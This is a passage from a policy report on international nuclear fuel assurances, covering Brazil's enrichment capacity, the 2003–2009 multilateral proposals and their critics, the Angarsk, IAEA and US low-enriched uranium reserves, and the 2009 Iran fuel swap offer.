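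Neither figure covers Angra 2, which is about twice the size of Angra 1 and relies on uranium enriched abroad. If fuel use is proportional to generating capacity, Resende can enrich between about 13% and 23% of the uranium Brazil's two reactors need. This estimate should still hold for 2026, because INB has not yet built the second phase. In May, one of its superintendents told Correio da Manhã (2026) that the company was still working on the expansion project and also needed a conversion plant.

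Brazil mines uranium and fabricates its own fuel assemblies, but it depends on foreign companies for several steps in between:

| Step | What Brazil does | What it buys abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and milling | Mines at Caetité, in Bahia | Some of its uranium concentrate |
| Conversion | No commercial plant | All of its conversion |
| Enrichment | Up to about 70% of Angra 1's needs | The rest for Angra 1 and all of Angra 2's |

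Resende therefore could not replace a lost foreign supplier for long, because it would need UF6 from abroad once its stocks ran out, however many centrifuges it had.

Russia is now the main supplier. Rosatom won a five-year contract in December 2022 to supply enriched uranium for Angra, according to the Russian news report *В «Росатоме» рассказали про расширение сотрудничества с Бразилией*, from Pskovskaya Lenta Novostei. In 2025 it won a tender to convert uranium from Caetité, and in June 2026 the two sides enlarged that contract by 25%. Petronotícias' *Rússia assina acordo para aumentar processamento de urânio do Brasil em 25%* says the contract also covers enrichment.

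INB wants the second phase to supply all the enriched uranium for Angra 1, 2 and 3. The Rio Times describes a plan for thirty more cascades over ten years, at a cost of 7 billion reais ($1.3 billion). INB does not have the money and hopes to raise it by offering partners mining rights, and Russian and Chinese companies have shown interest. *Восполнимый уран* (Sechkin, 2026) reported in November that INB would finish the expansion's basic design during 2026 and that Rosatom was preparing to bid for another Brazilian supply contract.

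## What was offered between 2003 and 2009, and why did the intended recipients object?

Between 2003 and 2009, governments, the nuclear industry and an American non-profit put forward about a dozen schemes to guarantee reactor fuel or to share the plants that enrich it. Most came from countries that already sold enriched uranium. In several early versions, the sponsors expected buyers to give up enrichment. Many intended buyers objected, including Brazil, which had been refused both fuel and technology. By 2009 the sponsors had dropped that condition from nearly all the schemes, but their main critics still opposed them.

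### Natanz, the Khan network and an expected boom

Iran's enrichment programme, including its plant at Natanz, came to light in late 2002. At about the same time North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors and said it would leave the NPT. Investigators then exposed a smuggling network around A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's enrichment programme. The network had passed centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Goldschmidt points out that Libya and Iran had each worked on centrifuges for more than 20 years without the IAEA detecting it.

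Governments also expected many more countries to build reactors. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, counted almost twenty countries without nuclear power that had announced plans since 2006 to build a reactor by 2020. Any of them might later want an enrichment plant, though the world hardly needed more. Glaser estimated that the enrichment plants already running, under construction or planned would meet at least 75% of demand for the next two decades.

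### ElBaradei's plan and the expert report

In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, proposed that enrichment and reprocessing take place only in plants under multinational control. An American government report had recommended something similar in 1946. ElBaradei meant his rule to cover everyone, including the nuclear-weapon states and countries outside the NPT, and he set no non-proliferation conditions for taking part. He later divided the plan into three steps:

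1. Guarantee the supply of fuel, and if necessary of reactors.
2. Put all new enrichment and reprocessing plants under multilateral control.
3. Convert the existing national plants.

The expert group that IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei appointed in 2004 judged each option by what the IAEA report calls "assurance of non-proliferation" and "assurance of supply and services". A jointly owned plant might provide the first because staff from several countries would watch one another, but the host could still expel the foreign staff and keep the machines. The group suggested starting with stronger commercial contracts and IAEA-backed guarantees, then voluntarily converting existing plants to joint ownership and building new joint ones. In return for an IAEA guarantee, a state would probably have to promise not to enrich uranium and accept the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors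 more information and wider access than ordinary safeguards do.

The group did not think anyone could simply impose ElBaradei's second and third steps. Yudin (2011), in the second of two studies titled *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, quotes the group's conclusion that a binding ban on national plants would change the scope of Article IV. States would probably accept such a ban only if it applied to all of them. But Yudin found that no country with enrichment technology had shown any willingness to discuss converting its own plants. Governments concentrated on the first step, which did not affect those plants.

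### Bush's attempt to close the list

In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed denying enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have working plants. ElBaradei's rule, by contrast, would also have bound the states that had them. Yudin reports that the administration had to drop the idea because both members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and non-supplier states opposed it. Some exporters wanted to remain free to acquire the technology themselves. Canada, for example, had no enrichment plant but was interested in acquiring one.

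In September 2005 the United States promised to dilute up to 17 tonnes of surplus HEU into reactor fuel as a reserve for states that gave up enrichment and reprocessing. American law required the reserve to stay under US control. Gregory Schulte, the US ambassador to the IAEA, admitted that this would reassure some countries but perhaps not others.

### Six ways to guarantee fuel

Yudin (2009), in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes twelve proposals made between 2005 and 2007. One of them, from the European Union, was only a list of criteria for judging the others. The main proposals used six mechanisms:

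| Mechanism | Main examples | Who promises what | What triggers supply | What the recipient gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers back each other up | World Nuclear Association; six-country concept (both 2006) | Other enrichers replace the one that fails | A political cutoff, once the IAEA confirms the buyer qualifies | Enrichment, or the guarantee if it pursues enrichment |
| Guaranteed export licences | British "enrichment bonds" (2006) | The supplier's government agrees in advance to license exports | A political cutoff, once the IAEA finds the conditions met | No enrichment rights, but it must accept the Additional Protocol |
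| Physical reserves | United States (2005); Nuclear Threat Initiative (2006); Russia (2007) | A government or the IAEA holds LEU | A political cutoff that the market cannot repair | Enrichment and reprocessing in the American version |
| Shared plant with secret technology | Russian centre at Angarsk (2007) | Russia guarantees shareholders access to enrichment | Ordinary purchase | Access to the technology |
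| Plant on international territory | German proposal (2007) | A multinational company enriches and the IAEA controls release | Ordinary purchase by a qualifying state | Access to the technology |
| Fuel leasing | Global Nuclear Energy Partnership (2006) | Suppliers provide fuel and take responsibility for it after use | Ordinary contract | At first, enrichment and reprocessing |

Russia and the IAEA later set up reserves of the third type. A reserve can also be "virtual", meaning that governments promise to release LEU if the IAEA asks. This is cheaper than stocking a physical reserve but leaves the fuel under the suppliers' control.

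### How the six-country concept would have worked

In May 2006 the World Nuclear Association (WNA), the industry's trade body, published a plan that the four main enrichment companies had helped to write. If a government stopped one company from delivering, the others would supply the missing enrichment in equal shares, with government stocks as a last resort. The buyer's country had to promise not to develop, build or operate an enrichment plant. The plan was meant to insure against government embargoes, but an agreement among companies could not override one.

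The next month France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States presented their own version. If a delivery failed and the buyer could not replace it on the market, the buyer's or the supplier's government could ask the IAEA for help. The IAEA would first rule out a commercial or technical cause. It would then check that the buyer's country had full-scope safeguards and the Additional Protocol in force, had no unresolved safeguards problems, and met international standards of safety and physical protection. The country also had to be "not pursuing sensitive fuel cycle activities", a phrase the proposal did not define. If the country passed, the IAEA would look for another supplier.

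The supplier governments asked more of recipients than they promised in return. They said they "should endeavor" to allow the replacement exports and would "in principle" avoid opposing one another's exports. Yudin observes that any country able to meet the conditions could already buy enrichment reliably on the open market. India would have failed the conditions because it lacked full-scope safeguards, and Argentina and Brazil would have failed because they ran enrichment plants and had not signed the Additional Protocol.

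Japan, which enriched uranium for its own reactors and hoped to export, objected to dividing the world into six suppliers and everyone else. It suggested an IAEA register of spare capacity at every step from uranium supply to fuel fabrication. Any member state could take part unless the IAEA's Board had found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. The register would provide warning of shortages and help buyers find sellers, but it would not guarantee any fuel. Yudin worried that inviting every member to contribute might encourage more of them to acquire sensitive technology.

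### The British and German proposals

Britain proposed enrichment bonds in September 2006 to address the weak promises in the six-country concept. The supplier's government, the buyer's government and the IAEA would sign an agreement before any dispute arose. The supplier's government would give up the right to refuse an export licence on political grounds, and the IAEA would decide whether the buyer had met the non-proliferation conditions. Germany and the Netherlands supported the idea, which Britain later renamed the Nuclear Fuel Assurance.

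Of all the schemes, this one came closest to solving the problem at Tarapur, where each shipment had needed a new American licence. Goldschmidt had proposed a similar "generic export license" in 2005. He argued that buyers need such licences even if they own part of an enrichment plant, citing Iran's experience with Eurodif. If the fuel is fabricated in another country, they may also need a licence from that country.

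In May 2007 Germany proposed an enrichment plant outside the host government's control. A country without enrichment would give the IAEA the administration of a site and some sovereign rights over it. A company set up by several interested states would pay for the plant and run it commercially. The centrifuges would be a "black box" that only their supplier could open. The IAEA would license and inspect the plant and control its exports, releasing uranium to any buyer that met criteria its Board had fixed in advance. Participants could still develop enrichment at home.

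Unlike Eurodif's foreign shareholders, who depended on French law and French export decisions, the owners of a plant of this kind would not have depended on the host country's. But the plant would have been hard to arrange, because the host had to be politically stable, in good standing under the NPT and willing to cede territory. Goldschmidt doubted that Urenco would see much commercial interest in such a complicated project, in which sensitive equipment would travel in containers with the status of diplomatic bags. By 2011 governments were pursuing four of the schemes, but not the German plant.

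Russia's Angarsk centre was much easier to set up because it used an existing Russian enrichment complex. Kazakhstan took a 10% stake in 2007. Other states could also buy shares, but Russia would keep at least 51% and all the technology, an arrangement Yudin compares with Eurodif. Goldschmidt thought buying into such a plant could be a mistake for a country with a small nuclear programme, because the country would then depend almost entirely on one supplier. He compared such partnerships to a marriage that would be difficult, long and costly to end. He thought neighbouring states would do better to form a joint purchasing company that could buy from several sellers.

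### Leasing fuel under the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership

The Bush administration announced the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership (GNEP) in February 2006. Under the plan, a group of advanced nuclear states would supply reactors and fuel to countries that refrained from enrichment and reprocessing. The suppliers would also take responsibility for the spent fuel, possibly by taking it back. GNEP was the only proposal with a specific offer on spent fuel, and many buyers found dealing with spent fuel harder than buying fresh fuel.

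Existing American reactors would discharge 100,000 to 130,000 tonnes of spent fuel, according to Yudin, but the law limited the country's planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada to 63,000 tonnes. GNEP proposed a new form of reprocessing that would leave the plutonium mixed with other highly radioactive elements, making it harder to use in a weapon. A new type of reactor would then burn the mixture. Critics thought the gain in security was minimal. Neither technology existed on a commercial scale, and developing them would probably take decades, so the United States was offering to take back fuel that it had no means of treating.

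According to Goldschmidt, only Russia could offer a complete fuel-leasing service in 2009, because its law let it keep foreign spent fuel without returning the waste. He considered leasing the most attractive arrangement for a country building its first reactor. The utility would pay a small charge on each unit of electricity into an account run by an international organisation, which would pay the supplier when the supplier took the fuel back.

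GNEP also unintentionally encouraged countries to try to become suppliers, because those that did not enrich uranium feared that the group of recognised suppliers might soon close to new members. Argentina, Australia, Canada and South Africa expressed interest in enrichment, and South Korea hoped to qualify as a supplier by developing a new method of treating spent fuel. Yudin thinks GNEP was one of several causes of this interest. The Obama administration later cancelled most of the programme.

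### What the intended recipients said

South Africa's minister of minerals and energy, Buyelwa Sonjica, warned against "another kind of cartel that would exclude full participation". She thought new conditions on supply could worsen existing inequalities and undermine the bargains on which the NPT rested. South Africa had already given up more than any supplier state was offering to give up, and had closed its enrichment plant after joining the treaty. It was now considering enrichment again, so it had a commercial interest as well as a principled objection.

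In May 2008 the NPT's members met to prepare for the treaty's next review conference. *Article IV and the nuclear fuel cycle* (Acheson, 2008) reports that members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, repeatedly invoked their "inalienable right" to nuclear technology. Indonesia said the multilateral plans owed too much to the industry's business interests and the strategic interests of nuclear-capable states. It warned that the plans might leave the profits to a few countries, and insisted that no arrangement should restrict the right to develop technology, "including sensitive technology". Brazil argued that a few exceptional cases of proliferation did not justify reinterpreting Article IV, and complained that some proposals ignored the successful record of safeguards. Malaysia likewise said that IAEA inspections already provided assurance against proliferation.

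The complaint about a new class of "haves" and "have-nots" was well founded. The NPT already divided states over nuclear weapons, and Bush's plan would have permanently divided them over enrichment too. Putting only new plants under multilateral control would not have solved this, because by Glaser's figures the existing and planned plants could supply most of the market for twenty years.

Another difficulty was deciding who was eligible. Bruno Pellaud, who had chaired the 2005 expert group, called the IAEA's Board "eminently political, not always free from external pressures". He expected an influential Board member that had refused fuel to a country to do all it could to stop the IAEA from supplying that country instead. He proposed that the Board write the rules and the IAEA's staff apply them. The staff would still have to establish that a cutoff was political, and Goldschmidt pointed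 out that they had neither the contracts nor the expertise to judge a commercial dispute. Arbitrators could judge one, but might take months or years.

### How the suppliers replied

Charles Curtis, who chaired an IAEA conference on the proposals in September 2006, answered that taking part would be voluntary and that a state using the backup would not have to "forfeit, or in any way abridge" its rights under Article IV. The Dutch ambassador told the 2008 meeting that any scheme should leave countries free to develop their own fuel cycle but offer "attractive alternatives". He acknowledged that many delegations distrusted the motives behind some of the proposals. Austria, which was not a nuclear supplier, wanted a system that treated all states equally. It had suggested eventually putting every enrichment and reprocessing plant under multilateral control.

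The suppliers also had a sound economic argument. A small new enrichment plant would almost certainly produce more expensive fuel than the existing market, so a country that only wanted electricity lost little by not building one. This argument did not address countries that hoped to sell enrichment or valued the technology for other reasons. Yudin also criticises the opponents for seldom saying what arrangement they would accept, and some of them for denying that national fuel cycles posed any proliferation risk.

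### Did every proposal come from a supplier?

Yudin says almost all the fuel proposals came from current or potential suppliers. Goldschmidt wrote in 2009 that all proposals for multinational fuel-cycle plants, a narrower group, had so far come from supplier states. The Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of Arab oil producers without enrichment plants, was an exception. It had proposed a consortium to enrich uranium for the Middle East, possibly in a neutral country outside the region.

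Goldschmidt attributes the buyers' lack of interest partly to a market that already worked well. He reasons that buyers who were seriously worried about supply would have explored new guarantees more actively. Glaser adds that about 80% of nuclear electricity came from countries that had enrichment plants or a share in a consortium. He describes fuel assurances as largely a solution to a problem that most countries did not have. The suppliers mainly wanted to prevent the spread of enrichment plants, and they offered supply security in return.

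The buyers' fears may still have been real. Some of the countries with the worst experience of supply would have failed the eligibility tests, so they had little reason to ask for these guarantees. The suppliers also designed the schemes without consulting prospective customers, which Yudin considers a serious weakness.

### The renunciation condition disappears

Within months, sponsors began to relax the condition that recipients give up enrichment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's offer of September 2006 was aimed at countries without enrichment plants, but it let the IAEA and its members set the conditions of access. In September 2007 sixteen countries joined the United States in signing a statement of principles for the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership (GNEP) that no longer asked anyone to give up enrichment or reprocessing. Russia had at first aimed its Angarsk centre chiefly at countries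 not developing enrichment, but by September 2008 its nuclear chief was describing the centre as open "without any political preconditions". Goldschmidt believes that ElBaradei had advised sponsors to remove the condition. The United States still sought promises to forgo enrichment and reprocessing in bilateral deals. The United Arab Emirates made such a promise in January 2009, and this was the origin of the so-called gold standard.

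WNA's *Ensuring Security of Supply in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a 2011 revision of the industry's 2006 plan, removed the requirement to forgo enrichment, even though the enrichment companies had the most to gain from keeping out competitors. In discussions with countries considering nuclear power, the association had found that the condition made existing suppliers look as if they were protecting a monopoly, and that it encouraged these countries to develop their own technology in case the suppliers later abused their position.

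Goldschmidt questioned whether dropping the condition would serve non-proliferation. A state could now enrich uranium and still claim emergency fuel, so suppliers would be insuring it without getting any commitment in return. But the states most determined to enrich would never have signed a promise not to.

In November 2009, Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela voted against the Russian fuel reserve at the IAEA's Board, even though it did not require any country to give up its rights. Yudin traces some of this lasting suspicion to the early proposals that had required it.

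## How do the Angarsk reserve and the IAEA bank work, and why has nobody drawn on them?

The IAEA's Board approved the Russian fuel reserve over those eight objections, with 23 votes in favour and three abstentions. A year later it approved a second reserve, which the agency would own, and the United States set up a third on its own territory. Together the three reserves hold enough low-enriched uranium (LEU) to refuel a large reactor about a dozen times. No government has announced a request for any of it.

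### Three stocks of uranium

Details of the Russian reserve come mainly from a study by Anton Khlopkov, a Moscow nuclear policy researcher, in a volume that Yudin edited in 2011. The IAEA has published the figures for its bank. The American figures are in the Department of Energy's *Notice of Availability* (2011) and in application rules in the Federal Register (2013).

| | Angarsk reserve | IAEA LEU Bank | American Assured Fuel Supply |
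|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Russia | IAEA | US Department of Energy |
| Site | Angarsk, Siberia | Ulba Metallurgical Plant, Oskemen, Kazakhstan | Westinghouse plant, Columbia, South Carolina |
| Size | 120 tonnes of UF6 | 90 tonnes of UF6 | About 230 tonnes of LEU |
| Enrichment | 2 to 4.95%, at least a third of it at 4.95% | Up to 4.95% | 4.95% |
| Who paid | Russia | Donors gave $150 million; Kazakhstan pays for storage | US government |
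| IAEA Board vote | 27 November 2009: 23 for, 8 against, 3 abstentions | 3 December 2010: 28 for, none against, 6 abstentions | None |
| Stocked | November 2010 | October to December 2019 | Dilution of weapons uranium from 2007, due to end in 2012 |

Russia's 120 tonnes of UF6 contain about 81 tonnes of uranium, a little more than one full core for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, though Russia said the reserve would fill such a reactor twice. The IAEA's 90 tonnes of UF6 contain about 61 tonnes of uranium, or two to three annual reloads. The US Department of Energy puts its own stock at about six reloads. It made the LEU from the surplus HEU that the United States had promised in 2005, and paid for the work with some of the LEU.

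The IAEA bank began with a $50 million offer from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), funded by the investor Warren Buffett. He made the money conditional on member states adding $100 million and the IAEA approving the plan. According to Physics Today's *IAEA launches fuel bank for low-enriched uranium* (2017), the United States gave $50 million, the European Union $32 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. This was expected to fund the bank for 20 years.

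None of the eight states that had opposed the Angarsk reserve voted for the IAEA bank, although the second Board vote looks much more favorable than the first. Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* lists the votes by country. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, Pakistan was absent, and Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board. American lobbying helped win support for the bank, as did a text stating that a state could use it without giving up the right to enrich uranium.

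### The enrichment centre at Angarsk

The International Uranium Enrichment Centre, also in Angarsk, is easy to confuse with the reserve. The centre is a company that routinely sells enrichment to its shareholders. The reserve is an emergency stock that the centre stores and would deliver. A country does not need shares in the centre to use the reserve.

Kazakhstan paid 2.6 million roubles, about $100,000, for a 10% stake in the Angarsk centre in 2007. Ukraine acquired another 10% in 2010, and Armenia was due to do the same, which would leave Russia with 70%. The centre owns no centrifuges but has reserved 600,000 SWU a year from the neighbouring Russian plant, so a 10% stake carries a right to 60,000 SWU a year. By Khlopkov's figures, that would cover 50 to 60% of the yearly refuelling of one large reactor, and Ukraine had fifteen reactors.

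Shareholders can't resell the product on the open market. By February 2011 the centre had made one delivery, a trial shipment in December 2008 to a customer it did not name. Khlopkov thought the centre's most serious weakness was that it had no enrichment capacity of its own.

### How much control the supplier keeps

A country that wants uranium from the Angarsk reserve applies to the IAEA's Director General, who can approve the request without the consent of Russia or the IAEA's Board. If he does, he notifies Russia, which has agreed in advance to issue the export licences. Russia then carries the uranium to the port of St Petersburg, where the IAEA takes ownership and transfers it to the buyer almost immediately, to limit the agency's liability for an accident. The buyer pays the average spot price for the month before the request.

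This removes the shipment-by-shipment decision that held up Tarapur's fuel, but Russia still physically controls the uranium, which is stored in Siberia and has to cross most of the country before anyone else can take possession of it. A government willing to break a supply contract might break this agreement too. The reserve is therefore most useful to a state whose dispute is with someone other than Russia.

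The American reserve gives the supplier far more discretion. The Department of Energy sells only to American companies, which may resell to a foreign reactor operator. The department must first confirm that the market cannot supply the fuel and get the State Department's agreement. The foreign country must have "good nonproliferation credentials", which the 2011 notice does not define, and the American seller needs an export licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. These terms would hardly have reassured India in 1980, when the same commission was refusing to license its fuel.

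### A withdrawal from the IAEA bank, step by step

If a utility loses its fuel supplier, only its government can apply to the IAEA bank. Under the IAEA's published criteria, the government must show that exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of LEU to a nuclear power plant. It must also be unable to get LEU on the commercial market, from another state or by any other means.

The request is most likely to stall here. The bank's criteria do not specify how many sellers must have refused, or whether an offer at three times the usual price counts as an available supply. The standard at Angarsk is easier to meet because the IAEA would consider a claim if there was prima facie evidence for it and no clear information against it. But Angarsk excludes any disruption with a technical or commercial cause, while the bank's "exceptional circumstances" might cover a war or a blocked transport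 route.

The IAEA then checks the country's safeguards record. The country must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the agency must have concluded in its most recent annual report that the country has not diverted declared nuclear material. The Board must also not be considering any safeguards issue in that country. This last condition gives the Board some influence over a decision that formally belongs to the Director General, because members can stop a delivery without voting against it if they keep a dispute about the applicant's safeguards open.

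If the Director General is satisfied, the country signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank before the uranium leaves. The IAEA's *Agreement Signed to Set Up a Low Enriched Uranium Reserve* valued Angarsk's 120 tonnes at about $250 million in March 2010. At that price, the 36 tonnes of UF6 in a typical reload would cost about $75 million. A shortage bad enough to justify a request would probably push the price up, and a poor country might have trouble paying.

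Next the uranium has to leave Kazakhstan. The host agreement, reproduced in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016), protects the stock better than French law protected Eurodif's foreign shareholders. The IAEA's uranium is immune from seizure and exempt from export bans, and Kazakhstan promises not to obstruct its movement. But the IAEA must tell Kazakhstan what it intends to export at least 90 days ahead, and give the route and exit point at least 30 days ahead. Notice alone could take three months unless the two sides shorten these periods in an emergency.

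Kazakhstan is landlocked, and the cylinders leave the plant by train. The IAEA has transit agreements with Russia and China, and in 2018 it hired Tenex, a Russian state company, to handle shipments across Russia, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank*. If Russia had caused the supply disruption, the recipient country would have to hope that Moscow honoured its transit agreement or that the cylinders could go through China.

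The recipient gets UF6, which no reactor can burn. A fabricator has to turn it into fuel assemblies of the right design, and may first have to dilute it if the reactor needs a lower enrichment. If the fabricator is in a third country, the recipient may need the IAEA's permission to send the uranium there, because the supply agreement forbids transfers the agency has not approved. The fabricator's government might also be the one that caused the supply disruption.

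Storing UF6 avoids having to stock fuel assemblies for every reactor design. In NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank*, Tariq Rauf, who coordinated the IAEA's work on the project until 2012, adds that fabrication does not raise the proliferation concerns that enrichment does. Both points are reasonable, but the buyer still has no guarantee that the UF6 will be fabricated into fuel.

The Ulba plant's sales director, quoted in a 2017 Reuters report carried by VOA, thought six months would be enough to supply the material and make the fuel. That would probably be soon enough for a utility that had just refuelled, but one waiting for its next reload with no spare fuel in storage would have to shut down.

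Finally, the IAEA uses the payment to refill the bank. The agency took more than two years to fill it the first time, from its call for bids in 2017 to the last delivery in December 2019. A second country that requested uranium before the bank was refilled might find little left.

### Would the states with grievances have qualified?

The IAEA bank did not exist when India, Brazil and Iran had their main disputes with suppliers, but its criteria can be applied to those cases in retrospect. For a present-day comparison, the last row covers a European Union country without nuclear weapons that owns Russian-designed reactors and loses its Russian fuel.

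| Case | Has a running power plant lost its supply? | Is LEU unobtainable elsewhere? | Clean safeguards record? | Comprehensive safeguards? | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1978 | Arguably: deliveries were late | Arguably: its agreement barred other suppliers | No known diversion of Tarapur fuel | No | No |
| Brazil, 1974 | No: its reactors were unfinished | No: European sellers were available | No known violation | No | No |
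| Iran, 1991 | No: it had no running power plant | Unproven: France refused | Yes, as far as inspectors knew | Yes | No |
| Iran, 2009 | No: Bushehr had not started and had its first fuel | No | No: the Board was considering its violations | Yes | No |
| European owner of Russian-designed reactors, today | Yes, if Russia stopped deliveries | No: Western companies sell LEU | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

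Of the historical cases, India came closest to qualifying. Its reactors at Tarapur were running, their fuel was late and India had promised to use no other supplier's, but it would have been ineligible because some of its other facilities were closed to inspectors. An earlier draft of the rules might have made it eligible. Goldschmidt noted in a 2009 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that the Director General's proposal required safeguards only on the uranium the bank supplied. Tarapur's fuel was already under safeguards. The Board adopted the stricter condition in 2010.

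Horner reports that India voted for the bank even though it could not use it, and said it would like to take part as a supplier. An American official told him that the bank was too small for India anyway and was meant for countries "just starting out". The British-led Nuclear Fuel Assurance, which the Board approved in March 2011, is stricter than the bank because it also requires NPT membership.

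The safeguards condition hardly matters in Brazil's case. In 1974 Brazil lost a promise of fuel for power stations it had not yet built, and the bank supplies only plants whose deliveries have been disrupted. Brazil has since accepted comprehensive safeguards, so it could qualify today if the market failed.

Iran could not have used a fuel reserve in either 1991 or 2009, for different reasons. In 1991 it had comprehensive safeguards and no dispute before the IAEA Board, but it had no running power reactor. It would have passed the safeguards test because the IAEA had not yet discovered its secret work on centrifuges. By 2009 the violations were public and Iran was ineligible. It was also seeking research reactor fuel enriched to almost 20%, which none of the reserves could have supplied.

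Iran's position at Angarsk was similar. Harvey's 2010 analysis, *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk*, judged Iran ineligible because of its safeguards violations and doubted it would scrap its enrichment plants for access to a reserve. A Russian news report from March 2010, *Russia, IAEA to sign deal on international nuclear fuel reserve bank*, suggested that Iran might gain access if it gave up enrichment or put it under the IAEA's full control. The formal terms contain no such condition. If the report reflected official thinking, it would have confirmed the critics' suspicion that renouncing enrichment remained an informal condition.

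The European country would meet the safeguards conditions, but it would probably not qualify because it could buy LEU from Urenco or from Orano, the French enricher. It would struggle instead to find fuel assemblies that fit its reactors, and the bank has no assemblies.

Few countries would meet these criteria. Every seller must refuse to supply the country or be unable to reach it, and the IAEA must have no open concern about its safeguards. This could happen to a small state that fell out with several powers over a war or a coup. As far as the public record shows, it has not happened to any state with a power reactor since the reserves opened.

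### Has anyone asked?

Nobody had requested uranium from the IAEA bank since it became fully operational in December 2019, according to a statement from the Ulba plant in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. Nobody had drawn on the Angarsk reserve either when Reuters reported on the Kazakh bank in 2017. As of October 2026, neither the IAEA nor the host governments have announced a request to either reserve, and the Department of Energy has announced no foreign sale from the American reserve. A government might have enquired quietly, but a shipment would be difficult to hide.

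The sponsors say they intended this lack of use. Before the vote, the IAEA described its bank as "designed to be used rarely", and Laura Holgate, who worked on the original proposal at NTI, said that "no one loses if the LEU is not used." Non-use therefore doesn't show whether the reserves have succeeded or failed, because a reserve that reassured everybody and one that reassured nobody would both go unused.

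Khlopkov told Reuters in 2017 that nobody had used Angarsk because the market had worked, and he hoped nobody would need the Kazakh bank either. Harvey had predicted in 2010 that few or no states might join the Russian scheme if they thought the market already gave them enough assurance. This explanation is probably sufficient for most countries. They can buy LEU from several companies, and a country with its first reactor often gets years of fuel from the builder under the same deal. Applicants to the bank must also try the market first.

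The market explanation fits less well for the states with the longest histories of being refused fuel. Iran was ineligible to use the reserves for most of their existence, and India and Pakistan are still ineligible because they do not accept comprehensive safeguards. But ineligibility does not fully explain the lack of interest, because Brazil and Argentina accept inspections of all their nuclear material and still abstained on the IAEA bank. They objected to the politics of the schemes and already had their own enrichment plants.

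The reserves also cover only a small part of what these states were denied. Brazil was refused enrichment technology, and Iran says France and Germany withheld uranium that already belonged to it. India needed spare parts as well as fuel, and wanted to reprocess its spent fuel. LEU is easier to replace than most of these. Yudin concluded in 2011 that LEU banks had only limited potential to assure supply. He thought jointly owned plants were more promising because they would give customers a stake in the business.

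The evidence suggests that most countries have not needed the reserves because the market has met their needs, and that the reserves meant little to the countries that worried most because of ineligibility and narrow cover. Those limits would have remained even if the market had performed badly. Some Kazakhs feared that the bank would be a useless expense, since their government pays for its upkeep and security, though at 90 tonnes the bank is fairly small.

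### Has a reserve persuaded anyone not to enrich?

No government is known to have given up enrichment because of any of the three reserves. The United Arab Emirates, which has power reactors but no enrichment plant and donated to the IAEA bank, had ruled out enrichment by January 2009, almost two years before the Board approved the bank and more than ten years before any uranium arrived. Its ambassador told NTI that it contributed because the bank suited its existing policy of relying on the international fuel market.

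A reserve could still have influenced a country that never seriously considered enrichment and so never announced a decision. When Khlopkov was asked in 2017 whether the bank would guarantee that new countries did not build enrichment plants, he answered "Of course not", but he thought it gave them an additional incentive not to. Nobody has yet identified a country that decided against enrichment because of that incentive.

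## Why did Iran turn down fuel offered in place of its own enrichment?

In October 2009 the United States, Russia and France offered Iran fuel for a small reactor in Tehran. Iran would have had to give up most of its enriched uranium about a year before the fuel arrived, and it refused. In 2026 an American envoy offered free fuel for ten years or more, and Iran refused again. Fear of a cutoff explains the first refusal better than the second, because Russia was supplying Iran's reactors without much difficulty at the time of the second offer.

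### The Tehran reactor's fuel

The Tehran Research Reactor makes medical isotopes and generates no electricity. The United States supplied the reactor, which started up in 1967 on fuel enriched to 90%, according to *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026), an analysis for the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. The United States stopped supplying fuel after the 1979 revolution. Iranian officials say Iran had already paid for more fuel and got neither the fuel nor a refund.

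Argentina took over, converting the reactor to fuel enriched to just under 20% and delivering about 116 kg of it in 1993. Under American pressure, however, Argentina cancelled contracts for equipment that would have helped Iran make fuel itself. Iran could therefore buy fuel for this reactor but not the means of making it. Brazil had faced a similar restriction in the 1970s.

The reactor uses 5 to 7 kg of this uranium a year by Davenport's figures, so the Argentine delivery was enough for roughly 17 to 23 years. In June 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it would run out around the end of 2010 and asked for help buying more. Iran was then enriching only to about 3.5%. If nobody sold it fuel, it would have a civilian reason to enrich uranium to 20%, which worried other governments. By the separative work formula, enriching uranium to 19.75% takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90%.

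### The swap of October 2009

American officials saw a chance to refuel the reactor with Iran's own uranium and so reduce a stock that was becoming large enough for a bomb. Iranian negotiators accepted the idea in principle in Geneva on 1 October. After technical talks in Vienna, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, circulated a draft agreement on 21 October. It worked as follows:

1. Iran would send 1,200 kg of its LEU to Russia in a single shipment by the end of 2009. This was about three-quarters of its stock.
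2. Russia would enrich the uranium further, to 19.75%.
3. France would make it into fuel assemblies.
4. Iran would receive about 120 kg of finished fuel roughly a year after its LEU had left.

The finished fuel would have kept the reactor running for about 17 to 24 years. The draft did not require Iran to stop enriching, although three Security Council resolutions did. Perkovich and Goldschmidt (2009), in *Establishing the Right Precedent in Supplying Fuel to Iran*, thought this could be a major gain for Iran and a first step towards letting it enrich to less than 5% under strict inspection. They wanted Iran to regularly send all its LEU abroad for fabrication. They also pointed out that the Council would first have to amend the same resolutions, because they forbade Iran to export LEU and other states to acquire it.

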